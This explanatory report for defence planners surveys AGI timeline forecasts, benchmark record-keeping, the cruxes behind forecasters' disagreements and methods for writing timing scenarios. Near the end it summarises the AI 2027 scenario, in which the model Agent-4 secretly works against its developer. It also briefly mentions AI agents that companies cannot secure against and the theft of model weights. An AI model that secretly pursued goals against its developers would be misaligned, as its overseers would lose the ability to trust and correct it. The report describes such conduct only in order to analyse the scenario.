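The high forecast for SWE-bench Verified may have failed because of the test rather than the models. OpenAI later audited 138 of its 500 problems and found that at least 59.4% of those had faulty checks that reject correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, so a model that passed only the others would score about 84%. Models can sometimes pass a faulty check anyway, but 88% was harder to reach than it looked.

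Respondents' least accurate benchmark forecast was for Cybench, which measures hacking skill, so that miss is also the most relevant to defence planners. Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high, which it did. In both cases, some respondents had expected companies to avoid reporting alarming results.

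### How AI 2027 has done

*AI 2027* includes many numerical predictions, partly so that the scenario could be graded later. Each result is a pace, where 1 means that events are on schedule and 0.5 means that they are taking twice as long. For example, the scenario had the leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, six months after publication, a pace of roughly a third.

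*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace the AI 2027 scenario predicted. This figure is an average across categories of prediction. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of them were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. If the 65% pace continued, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking place during 2027. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moves it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

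The grade depends on which of the project's predictions is compared with reality. METR's 80% time horizon was growing 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the project's April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the project's published graph, which contained an error.

In August 2026 the project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* leaves out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025, so the higher estimate doesn't show that real progress was catching up with the scenario. The dropped benchmarks included SWE-bench Verified, on which the scenario had been much too optimistic. The scenario's revenue forecast was too low. Todd notes that the leading company in the scenario earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic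 was earning about $65 billion.

The scenario did worst on politics and security, which a ministry might care about most. Its largest numerical error was on public attention to AI, which hadn't risen at all in the survey the authors chose. It predicted that China would merge its AI projects and devote its resources to acquiring chips, but as far as the authors could tell, China had done neither. The scenario's leading company could by then keep out major criminal hacking groups, but the authors doubt that Anthropic or OpenAI can, since neither is yet secure against its own AI agents.

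All these grades come from the people who wrote the scenario. They published their data and admitted several errors, but someone else might have chosen different measures.

### The forecast of 2054

In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a major open mathematics problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. If the solution is correct, it came about 28 years earlier than the median researcher expected.

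The forecast of 2054 looks far too late, but mathematicians have not yet validated the solution, which is the most famous result behind that judgement. Todd thinks validation could take several years. In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by the same unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, though people must still check that the formal statement matches the original problem. OpenAI warned that results without such a proof could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026).

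Hardly anyone predicted this. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted it in July 2025, but Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

The survey's dates are also hard to reconcile. The researchers' 50% date for machines that beat people at *every* task was 2042, twelve years before their date for AI solving a problem of this kind. The two dates don't strictly contradict each other, because no human had solved most of these problems either, and AI Impacts asks different people different questions. But the gap suggests that the respondents hadn't compared the two milestones very carefully.

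### Forecasts that came too early

Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, though Todd thinks only slightly. His rule of thumb is that what they predicted would take six months took between six and eighteen. That is a fairly good record for short-range claims about AI products. Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 is an exception, and longer-range forecasts may be off by more than a factor of three.

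Large effects on economic output and employment have not appeared either. Todd and most other forecasters expected this, but some of the 421 volunteers thought AI's effect on jobs would push public concern above 5% by the end of 2025. Revenue can exceed every forecast without much effect on national output, because $100 billion a year is well under 1% of the American economy.

### What a good benchmark record is worth

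Forecasters' records on benchmarks would help planners choose between AGI dates if accuracy differed between people with early dates and people with late ones. In the survey of 421 volunteers, those who expected HLMI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Epoch AI uses Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil to illustrate why this might happen. Their AGI dates are far apart, largely because they disagree about how much a benchmark score indicates about progress towards AGI. They could agree on every score for years without either having to change his AGI date.

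The Forecasting Research Institute also found that participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions in its tournament had almost no correlation with their estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100. Skill at forecasting over three years may not carry over to questions about decades, whether they concern catastrophic risk or the date of AGI.

A human-level score on RE-Bench doesn't mean that AI can do AI research, because the benchmark's tasks, like METR's, are tidier than real work. A model gets one well-defined problem at a time and quick feedback, while AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many experiments running at once.

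Military effect is even further removed from the benchmark score. In a Cybench task, the organisers have planted a weakness and nobody is defending the system. An enemy's network may contain no usable weakness, and its defenders may have AI as well. A ministry with an accurate forecast of the Cybench score would know that attackers were getting better tools, but not how many of its own networks they could enter.

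### Shared evidence and interested parties

Surveys, prediction markets and computing models have all shifted towards earlier AGI dates, and Sarma and colleagues think this agreement makes the shift stronger evidence. But forecasters share much of their evidence, and their past errors tended to be in the same direction. Experts, superforecasters and the public all gave forecasts that were too low for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, so comparing the groups would have falsely reassured a planner.

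AI companies have an interest in how their models score on benchmarks. They decide which scores to publish and train their models to do well on the tests that customers notice. Test questions can also end up in the training data. Sarma and colleagues say this has happened with many widely used tests, and they want organisations outside the companies to run tests with secret questions.

A company can also remove the measure a forecast depends on. The AI Digest's survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk level for persuasion, meaning AI's ability to change people's minds. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its risk framework in April 2025, so nobody could score the question. The other risk-level questions had a related weakness because they asked what a company would decide about its own products.

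Forecasts can also change the outcome. If a forecast of early AGI persuades investors to pay for more chips and researchers, AGI may arrive sooner. Sarma and colleagues treat investment as useful evidence because investors have their own money at stake. But where investors are acting on published forecasts, a planner who counts both is partly counting the same opinion twice. An alarming forecast may also persuade companies or governments to slow down, so that AGI arrives later than predicted. The AI Futures Project now assumes the fastest technically feasible pace, so a late arrival after such a slowdown wouldn't prove its forecasts wrong. Anyone who checks forecasts against events should therefore record whether the conditions each forecast assumed were met.

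### Weighting a source

A planner who combines several distributions has to decide how much weight each deserves. One simple rule is

$$w_i = \frac{R_i\,C_i / g_i}{\sum_j R_j\,C_j / g_j}$$

where *R* reflects the source's record, *C* runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely its question matches the planner's, and *g* is the number of sources on the list that rely mainly on the same evidence.

A planner can compare two sources' records by dividing the probability that one gave to what happened by the probability that the other gave. Multiplying these ratios across questions overstates the evidence when the results share a cause. For the four AI questions in the 2022 tournament, the product favours the experts over the superforecasters by about 65 to 1, but all four results had much the same cause, which was that language models improved faster than expected. Counting them as a single surprise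 means taking the fourth root, which gives a ratio of about 2.8. Even this overstates the experts' advantage, since the two groups were equally accurate over all 38 questions. Until many more forecasts have been settled, it seems sensible to keep *R* between a half and 2.

For closeness, a forecast of when AGI will first exist could get *C* = 1, and a forecast of when it will be on sale and widely recognised could get 0.5. For independence, three forecasters who all work from METR's data would each have *g* = 3, so together they would count as one. A forecaster's financial interest needs separate treatment, because giving the forecast less weight reduces the bias without removing it. The planner can calculate the result with and without that forecast and see whether the difference matters.

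The table applies the rule to Daniel Kokotajlo and the expert panel. It uses the previous section's chances of AGI by the end of 2028, at least 35% for Kokotajlo and 4% for the panel. The values of *R* and *C* are assumptions, and *g* is 1 for both.

| Planner's view | Kokotajlo | Panel | Chance of AGI by end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 50% | 50% | at least 20% |
| Kokotajlo has the better record (*R* = 1.5 against 1) and the closer question (*C* = 1 against 0.5) | 75% | 25% | at least 27% |
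| The panel has the better record (*R* = 1.5 against 0.5) and both questions are equally close | 25% | 75% | at least 12% |

A planner who needs the 10% date would have to aim for 2028 or earlier under all three sets of weights. The chance of transformative AI by 2028 stays above 10% even for the sceptic in the last row, who could argue that *AI 2027* is a single scenario, that its authors graded it themselves, and that it was still too fast.

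## Finding out why forecasters disagree

A planner can use weights to combine Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast with the expert panel's, but the weights don't explain why the two differ. A planner who knows the reason can watch for evidence that would settle the disagreement. Sometimes the reason also shows that the disagreement doesn't affect the planner's decision.

More information doesn't reliably make forecasters agree. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines. METR reports that much of the evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers in both organisations were very unsure how to read it. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks disagreement about AI's impact persists partly because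 each side has a story for why the other is systematically wrong.

### Taking a disagreement apart

Forecasters often disagree partly because they are answering different questions, so it makes sense to check for that before looking for deeper causes.

1. Give both forecasters the same milestone. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Tamay Besiroglu first said his date for an AI remote worker depended on whether it had to do most remote tasks or all of them. His fellow guest Ege Erdil said he meant "literally everything". On that definition, Besiroglu's date was only about five years, or 20%, earlier than Erdil's.
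2. Check that both are timing the same stage. Erdil has given 2045 as his median for automating all remote work, but 2055 to 2060 for US economic growth above 5% a year, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*. Comparing the growth date with someone else's date for a laboratory system would add at least ten years to the gap.
3. Compare the chance each forecaster gives to arrival by a date that matters to the plan, instead of comparing medians.
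4. Look for the crux, the question whose answer would change a forecaster's date.

People can argue for hours about a question that isn't a crux. Two forecasters may disagree about whether language models really understand language, yet give the same date whichever answer is right. To test for this, ask each forecaster three things: how likely the disputed claim *C* is, how likely AGI is by the chosen date if *C* is true, and how likely it is if *C* is false. Each forecast should then satisfy

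$$P(\text{AGI}) = P(C)\,P(\text{AGI} \mid C) + (1 - P(C))\,P(\text{AGI} \mid \text{not } C)$$

If the forecasters roughly agree on both conditional questions and differ only over *P(C)*, their disagreement about *C* explains the whole gap. If their conditional answers also differ, they have another crux to find.

### RAND's three cruxes and three types

In RAND's report, Sarma and colleagues trace most of the real disagreement to three cruxes. The capability crux is whether current methods, with more computing power and data, are enough to reach AGI. The takeoff crux is how fast AI improves once it reaches human level at key cognitive tasks. The diffusion crux is how fast such AI changes the economy and society.

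Opinions on takeoff fall into roughly three groups. Some people expect a gradual takeoff, in which AI speeds up its own development slightly, then modestly, then dramatically, with visible effects at each step. Others expect a feedback loop inside one company to compress years of progress into months or weeks, possibly before outsiders notice. Still others think shortages of hardware, data or ideas could keep superintelligence a decade or more away even after AI can do all the research.

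From the answers to these cruxes, Sarma and colleagues derive three types of forecaster, one of which has a moderate and a sceptical version.

| Type | Are present methods enough? | Takeoff | Diffusion | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalist | yes, with small improvements | fast, because AI does the research | probably fast | late 2020s to early 2030s |
| Paradigm-shift advocate (moderate) | no, but targeted innovations would be | gradual | uncertain | mid-2030s to 2040s |
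| Paradigm-shift advocate (sceptical) | no, AI needs a new approach | too early to ask | not stated | 2050s or later |
| Economic sceptic | possibly | may be fast inside laboratories | slow | economic transformation in the 2040s or later |

The economic sceptic's date is for when transformation will happen, so it can't go into the four timing scenarios. The same sceptic might well expect AGI to exist by 2028. The table also has no row for someone who thinks present methods will keep working but doubts that AI can greatly speed up its own development. That doubt is Erdil's main disagreement with Kokotajlo.

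Several well-known people don't fit the types either. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030, although he has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities. He combines a scaling maximalist's timeline with a paradigm-shift advocate's view of present models.

Sarma and colleagues cite Paul Christiano's 2018 essay as the standard case for gradual takeoff. He defined gradual takeoff as the economy doubling over four years before it first doubles in one year. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that in November 2026 Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI capable of overthrowing the government would exist within a year. If such a system soon doubled the economy in a single year, the four-year doubling would not have had time to happen first.

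RAND places Gary Marcus at the sceptical end of the paradigm-shift advocates, which implies a date in the 2050s or later. Yet Marcus sided with Demis Hassabis's January forecast of 2031 to 2036. He may have been endorsing Hassabis's caution more than his dates, since he committed himself only to the view that AGI won't arrive this decade. The Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, whom RAND also counts as a paradigm-shift advocate, said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", though it could take much longer. Some of the dates given by the best-known critics of present methods therefore fall in the middle scenario (2029 to 2035), and a planner who assumes that these critics all expect "2050s or later" will misread them.

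### Whether present methods are enough

The case for continued scaling begins with a regularity that researchers have found over several orders of magnitude of computing power. If *L* is a language model's error in predicting text and *C* is now the computing power used to train it, then roughly

$$L = a\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where *a* and *α* are constants. Each doubling of computing power reduces the error by the same fraction. If *α* is 0.05 (an assumption), a doubling cuts it by 3.4%. Believers in scaling see no particular reason for this pattern to stop, and they point to the breadth of what models have learned along the way, from medicine to programming.

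Anthropic's Dario Amodei is probably the most prominent of these forecasters. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Amodei still thinks, as he did in 2017, that progress depends mainly on computing power, the amount and quality of data, the length of training and an objective that works at any scale. He gave a 90% chance of a "country of geniuses" within ten years. Much of his remaining doubt concerns tasks whose results are hard to verify, but he thinks models already apply much of what they learn from verifiable tasks to other work.

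The formula predicts how well a model will predict text, but not what else the model will be able to do. LeCun argues that a system trained only to predict the next word lacks an internal model of the world, grounding in the senses and the ability to plan. He proposes an alternative that learns abstract representations by observing the world. In September 2026 he still called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reported in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*.

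Marcus's objection depends on the demanding definition of AGI that he shares with Hassabis. Under that definition, a system must come up with a breakthrough conjecture, which is much harder than proving one. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, put AGI about a decade away in Dwarkesh Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, partly because AI agents could not keep learning from experience as an employee does.

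Training data may also run out. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that sometime between 2026 and 2032, language models will have used up the high-quality public text written by people. Companies now also train models on practice tasks and on text that other models generate, but nobody knows how far these can replace human writing.

The 2026 results are hard to reconcile with the strongest versions of the case against scaling. If models could do little more than imitate their training data, they should have struggled with the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, yet the best score rose from almost nothing to well over half in six months. GPT-6 Astra scored far higher still with OpenAI's memory-management software, so LeCun could fairly say that language models need added parts. That would matter to a theory of intelligence, but a planner has to prepare for what the whole system can do.

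Marcus's objection has held up better. Even if OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is correct, people posed that problem, so a proof wouldn't meet his standard. METR found that models designed no useful tests for AI, which also suggests they are still weak at deciding what is worth doing. And both sides expected benchmark scores to keep rising, as Sarma and colleagues point out, so higher scores alone can't settle the dispute.

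Learning on the job is still unresolved. Amodei expects models to manage with what they can hold in working memory during a task, which he places between human short-term and long-term memory. thezvi thinks companies are right to concentrate on practice tasks for now, because these clearly improve models and learning on the job doesn't yet work. If models still can't learn this way in future, they could be excellent at self-contained projects but a poor replacement for someone who has spent ten years on one weapons programme.

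However, AGI could arrive early even if present methods are not enough to reach it. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* reports Patel's view that AI research resembles the mathematics at which models already excel, where great persistence finds many results that people overlooked. If he is right, AI could help find the methods it lacks. Some sceptics reply that present systems can't make the conceptual leaps needed to invent their successors. As of October 2026, METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, which supported the sceptics. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also estimate that new ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find, which would make an intelligence explosion less likely.

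When AGI arrives therefore depends largely on whether present methods are enough to automate the search for better ones. A forecaster can agree with LeCun about language models and still expect AGI by 2030 if they think those models can automate that search.

### How fast organisations put AI to use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a well-known case for slow diffusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Sarma and colleagues draw on it to explain how a capable technology can take decades to change an economy. Firms have to reorganise their work around it, regulators have to approve it, and physical work needs robots and factories as well as software. Workers and the public may resist it. Firms also spend heavily on retraining and reorganisation before they benefit, so measured productivity can stay flat or dip before it rises, which economists call the productivity J-curve. In Bankless'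 *AI DEBATE* with Kokotajlo, Narayanan argued that AI is powerful but ultimately controllable and slow to reshape society.

People who expect fast diffusion reply that electric motors could not help a manager reorganise the factory, whereas a capable enough AI might adapt itself to an organisation, learn the work and solve the problems that slow its adoption. Firms that waited might also lose out to competitors. One speaker on Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* said that diffusion was already extraordinarily fast, and that the roadblocks people expected did not seem to exist in practice so far.

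Software is a good place to test this because the product is digital and developers already use AI. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). At the 180% upper end, developers were doing more than twice as much coding per release as before.

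A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that coding takes 36% of the time behind a release, that AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, and that everything else takes as long as before. Each release then takes 77% as long, which allows 30% more releases. The 36% is an assumption chosen to match this result. On these figures, even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%, unless AI also sped up design, review and testing. The flat downloads suggest a further limit, since people may not want much more software than they already have.

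Firms are adopting AI steadily, but most do not yet report any effect on profit. The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on the same Census Bureau question (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, 2026; Alex Tabarrok, *AI and Employment*, 2026). If the share kept rising by four percentage points every eight months, half of all firms would use AI by about 2031. Adoption usually speeds up in the middle, so they may reach that level sooner. Large firms are further ahead. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit was unchanged at 37%.

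So far the evidence looks more like Narayanan and Kapoor's account than like instant transformation. The early part of a J-curve would look the same, so we can't tell from it how large the eventual effect will be. The evidence also doesn't test the claim about AI that deploys itself, because today's systems still need people to deploy them.

Amodei's forecasts show that someone inside an AI company can easily overestimate how fast AI will spread. He predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. According to thezvi, who considers the prediction clearly wrong, Amodei says it came true at Anthropic but concedes that it hadn't yet happened across the industry.

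How quickly AI spreads through armed forces depends on which obstacles it can remove. It could draft the documents for a security approval in an afternoon, but an official would still have to accept the risk of connecting it to a classified network, while an attacker needs no such approval. Slow diffusion is also no reason for a ministry to relax. Sarma and colleagues cite Jeffrey Ding's argument that, in past technological revolutions, the great powers that gained most were those whose institutions could spread a technology widely, whether or not they had invented it.

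### Kokotajlo and Erdil in November 2026

Kokotajlo and Erdil have argued about timelines for years. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Erdil recalled that their timelines had differed by a factor of about ten in a 2023 dialogue, with Cotra's in between. According to a later comment on that dialogue, in *AI Timelines*, progress had been substantially faster than in Erdil's median scenario, and Kokotajlo's expectations for 2024 had been somewhat too aggressive.

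Kokotajlo and Erdil met again for a podcast published on 27 November 2026. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, says that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027 and that Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. The two dates are 13 years apart.

Most of that gap disappears when they forecast the same event. The last few jobs, and perhaps robots, could delay full automation until long after AI has overtaken human experts at research. In Patel's summary, Kokotajlo puts the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at over 50%, and Erdil puts it at around 20%. Both are forecasting when such a system will exist, but Kokotajlo's estimate assumes that nobody substantially slows the AI companies down.

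In the conversation, Erdil gave 10–20% for the next three years, a period that runs almost a year past the end of 2028. The summary's "around 20%" is for a shorter period, so it is at the high end of what he said.

The gap is smaller still for a planner who needs the date by which the chance of arrival reaches 10%. If each man's probability builds up evenly to the end of 2028, Kokotajlo reaches 10% in about April 2027 and Erdil in about December 2027. If Erdil's true figure is 10% over three years, his date moves to November 2029. Their 10% dates are therefore roughly eight months to two and a half years apart, even though their medians differ by more than a decade.

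Erdil said the main disagreement is over a "software-only singularity", in which better AI would use a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed outside data so much more efficiently that ten years of progress might take about six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to make this likely soon. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, and expects weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data to disappear quickly after that.

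The formula from earlier in this section can be used to check whether this crux is big enough to explain the gap. Suppose both men would give a 90% chance of AI better than every expert before 2029 if the software loop takes off, and 5% if it doesn't. If Kokotajlo gives the loop a 55% chance and Erdil 15%, their forecasts come to 52% and 18%, close to the reported ones. Disagreement about the loop could therefore account for nearly all of the gap. However, the 90% and 5% are invented, and an interviewer would have to ask both men for their real figures.

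They agreed on more than Patel had expected. Both thought that their probabilities were not hugely different, and that either was high enough to make a workable plan necessary. They also agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if making superintelligence go well will require a global treaty. Erdil, the sceptic of the two, expects that within a year AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online games shop, and use robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

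They also disagreed about how AI systems would treat people they far outnumbered and outthought, a question outside RAND's three cruxes. Part of that dispute was over how reassuring it is that current models mostly behave well. Someone who accepted Erdil's dates but shared Kokotajlo's fears would prepare for a different kind of danger from someone who agreed with Erdil on both.

How much the gap should change a plan depends on what each measure costs. Suppose that a measure costs *K* and brings a benefit *B* if the explosion happens before 2029, and nothing otherwise. With *p* as the chance of the explosion, it is worth buying when

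$$p\,B > K$$

The benefit of a measure has to be more than twice its cost at a probability of 50%, and more than five times its cost at 20%. The two men should therefore agree to buy anything with a benefit-to-cost ratio above five and reject anything below two, and differ only over measures in between. Pausing AI development may be one of these, since it would be very expensive and Erdil thinks it is too early. Backup communications or an emergency plan for a major cyber attack would probably be worth buying at either probability if they work at all.

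### What would change each side's mind

| Crux | Observation that should make dates later | Observation that should make dates earlier | In time to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are present methods enough? | much larger models score higher on familiar tests but stay unreliable on unfamiliar work | an AI learns a new job over several weeks and keeps what it has learned | possibly, for the middle scenario |
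| How fast is takeoff? | AI does a growing share of AI research, but progress gets no faster | progress keeps accelerating although the supply of chips grows no faster than before | perhaps only months before the early scenario |
| How fast is diffusion? | capable AI is on sale for years and most firms report no effect on profit | releases and profits rise as fast as coding output | too late for the early scenario, but in time for many economic policies |

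To find out whether present methods are enough, Sarma and colleagues would check whether models that cost $10 billion or more to train can handle new kinds of problem that require reasoning about cause and effect. No one yet knows how to design a test that can tell real understanding of a new problem from clever reuse of solutions to old ones. Disappointing results would also take longer to interpret than good ones, because a single failed model might only show that one company made mistakes.

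The most informative evidence on takeoff is inside the AI companies. METR's investigation took eleven weeks, and Anthropic's Sam McCandlish promised that the company's own analysis of its pace would follow within weeks, according to ETV Bharat. If one company automates its research in 2027 and capabilities then grow within months, a yearly assessment could easily miss the change. People also need to agree in advance on what to look for. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is still unclear what counts as AI-driven self-improvement. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy, according to thezvi.

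Forecasters may be unable to settle their dispute about diffusion gradually, because it is partly about how AI far more capable than today's would overcome obstacles. A ministry can still use its own trials to measure, for example, how long an AI tool takes to get from purchase to daily use. Its own delay matters more to its plans than the national average.

Waiting to see whether Kokotajlo or Erdil is right would be a slow way to choose between them. Erdil gives an 80% chance that no explosion happens before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives at most 50%. If Kokotajlo's figure is exactly 50%, a planner who trusted them equally at the start would, after two years without an explosion, put 62% on Erdil's view and 38% on Kokotajlo's.

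## Writing alternative timing scenarios

A ministry can't wait for forecasters like Kokotajlo and Erdil to settle their dispute, but it can work out what it would do if either were right. To do this, its planners write a scenario for each possible arrival period and check their plans against all of them. For example, a hypothetical ministry might have to divide its 2027 to 2032 budget between defending its networks against AI-enabled attacks and buying computing power to run its own AI. Its planners would go through six steps.

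1. State the decision, including who makes it and by when.
2. Choose the uncertainties that would change it. How soon attackers get much better tools would change this budget. Whether AI is conscious would not.
3. Give each uncertainty a few possible values and list every combination.
4. Discard the combinations that contradict themselves, and merge those that would lead to the same decision.
5. Write the path from today to each remaining future, with dated signs that someone in the ministry could observe.
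6. Test the plan against each scenario. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) suggests asking where the plan fails and what planners need to start, stop or adapt today.

### From 512 combinations to five scenarios

Morphological analysis is a systematic way to do the middle steps. In July 2025 the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, published five AI scenarios it had built this way.

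CFG says it started with 25 factors that could change major decisions. The team cut these to nine, mostly by removing factors that were largely causes or effects of others. It dropped job losses, for example, because they depend on how well AI can work alone. It also dropped a Chinese invasion or blockade of Taiwan, which it treated as a cause of chip shortages and of an arms race. A defence ministry would probably put Taiwan back, since it might have to respond to the invasion or blockade.

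Each of the nine factors became a yes-or-no question. One is whether AI agents can speed up AI research as a whole at least threefold. Another is whether at least 20 countries, including the United States and China, have agreed to binding limits on the most powerful models. The nine questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations of answers.

Nobody needs to read through all 512 combinations, because a single pair of incompatible answers rules out many at once. CFG judged that the United States and China would not launch huge rival AI projects unless AI could already speed up AI research. That rule alone removes 128 combinations, a quarter of the total.

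Exclusions are easy to get wrong. CFG meant to leave out futures with powerful open-weight models (which anyone can download) and no large-scale misuse, because it thought them less useful to policymakers, though plausible. However, the pair of answers its account gives for this exclusion describes futures in which the safeguards fail, which CFG meant to keep. A ministry should write down the reason for each exclusion so that colleagues can spot such mistakes and reconsider a rule if circumstances change.

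The team then grouped the surviving combinations into about ten stories and asked outside experts to comment. The experts persuaded the team that an arms race could lead to a long standoff as well as the acute conflict it had assumed, so the arms race scenario now has both endings. CFG's *The future of AI* arranges the final scenarios by whether automated research makes AI improve quickly and whether one developer dominates or several compete. The five scenarios are Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, each with two endings.

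### Four published sets

*AI 2027* is a single story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, which builds AI mainly to speed up its own research. In January 2027 its model Agent-2 triples the pace of its algorithmic progress, and in February Chinese spies steal the model. By March the company is running 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which codes better than any human. The copies speed up progress only fourfold because other parts of research become bottlenecks. Agent-3's successor, Agent-4, secretly works against the company. In October someone leaks evidence of this, and a committee of officials and executives must decide whether to stop using Agent-4 while a Chinese competitor is two months behind. The story then splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending.

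Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote their scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people.

The Government Office for Science first built its scenarios in 2023 from five uncertainties. Taking the two extremes of each gave 32 combinations. It narrowed these to 13 by checking them for consistency, and experts then voted for the final five. The 2026 edition uses six uncertainties: capability, access to models, security, adoption, job losses and global cooperation. It leaves out UK government action so that departments can test their own policies against the scenarios.

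Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios* reports on a workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, ran it with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. The organisers made 30 combinations from five rates of progress, two levels of human control over AI and three levels of competition. They then chose five scenarios, favouring extreme ones that governments tend to neglect.

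| Set | Purpose | Method | Dates | Military content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | to predict as accurately as possible | one story with two endings | from mid-2025, with AI overtaking people in 2027 | theft of a model, retaliatory cyberattacks, forces moving around Taiwan |
| CFG | to help policymakers test policies | nine yes-or-no factors | from 2025 to as late as 2032 | an invasion of Taiwan in one ending, waves of cyberattacks in another |
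| Government Office for Science | to give UK departments a shared baseline | six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5 | 2030, with an outlook to 2040 | target selection in seconds, drone swarms, dependence on foreign models |
| CIGI and Privy Council Office | to expose neglected security risks | three uncertainties, 30 combinations | 2030 | autonomous weapons, threats to nuclear deterrence, war between states with superintelligence |

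A ministry can't use any of these sets as they are to plan for different arrival dates. In the fastest UK scenario, Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks "from 2029 onwards", which is just too late for the early scenario. None of the sets extends to the 2040s, so for an arrival then they show only what the world might look like around 2030 if AGI is still far away.

The Canadian set also skips AGI and goes straight to superintelligence, because the organisers expected superintelligence to follow AGI almost immediately. Whether takeoff would be that fast is disputed. If it is gradual, armed forces might spend years with AGI but no superintelligence, a situation this set does not cover.

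Planners also cannot infer an outcome's probability from the number of scenarios that include it. Three of the five Canadian scenarios involve superintelligence by 2030 because the organisers wanted to examine it, not because they thought it 60% likely.

### Reading a scenario as a forecast

A detailed scenario can't be more probable than a vaguer one that includes it. It often feels more probable, because each detail helps the reader picture how things could happen. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI has a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. If it does, there is a 40% chance that a rival state steals the model, and such a theft has a 25% chance of leading to military moves around Taiwan. The probability of the whole sequence is

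$$0.30 \times 0.40 \times 0.25 = 0.03$$

A ministry that prepared only for this sequence would be ready for a tenth of the cases in which AGI arrives early. But it would be just as wrong to dismiss early AGI on the grounds that one scenario for it has only a 3% chance of happening.

In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland accepts that vaguer claims are more likely to be true, but thinks a specific hypothesis can be worth gaming out even if it is unlikely.

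Many readers also took 2027 to be the authors' median date for AGI. It had been close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, but by publication his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median was December 2030 and Lifland's was January 2035.

The Washington Post compared the scenario's year with Kokotajlo's new median, which made his forecast seem to have moved by about three and a half years when it had moved by about two and a half. The Guardian and others presented the default output of the project's new model as Kokotajlo's view, although the default settings were Lifland's. Anyone tracking a forecaster should record whether each date is a median, a most likely year or a model's output, and compare only dates of the same kind.

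### One vivid story or several

The best argument for a single detailed story is that its writers have to answer hard questions. To describe the theft of Agent-2, Kokotajlo and colleagues had to work out how spies would get several terabytes of data out of a guarded data centre. In their account, about 25 servers each leak 4% of the model, and the active part of the theft takes under two hours. A security officer can compare these details with real defences, but can't do the same with a general warning about model theft. A vivid story is also easier to remember, and staff can use it in a war game.

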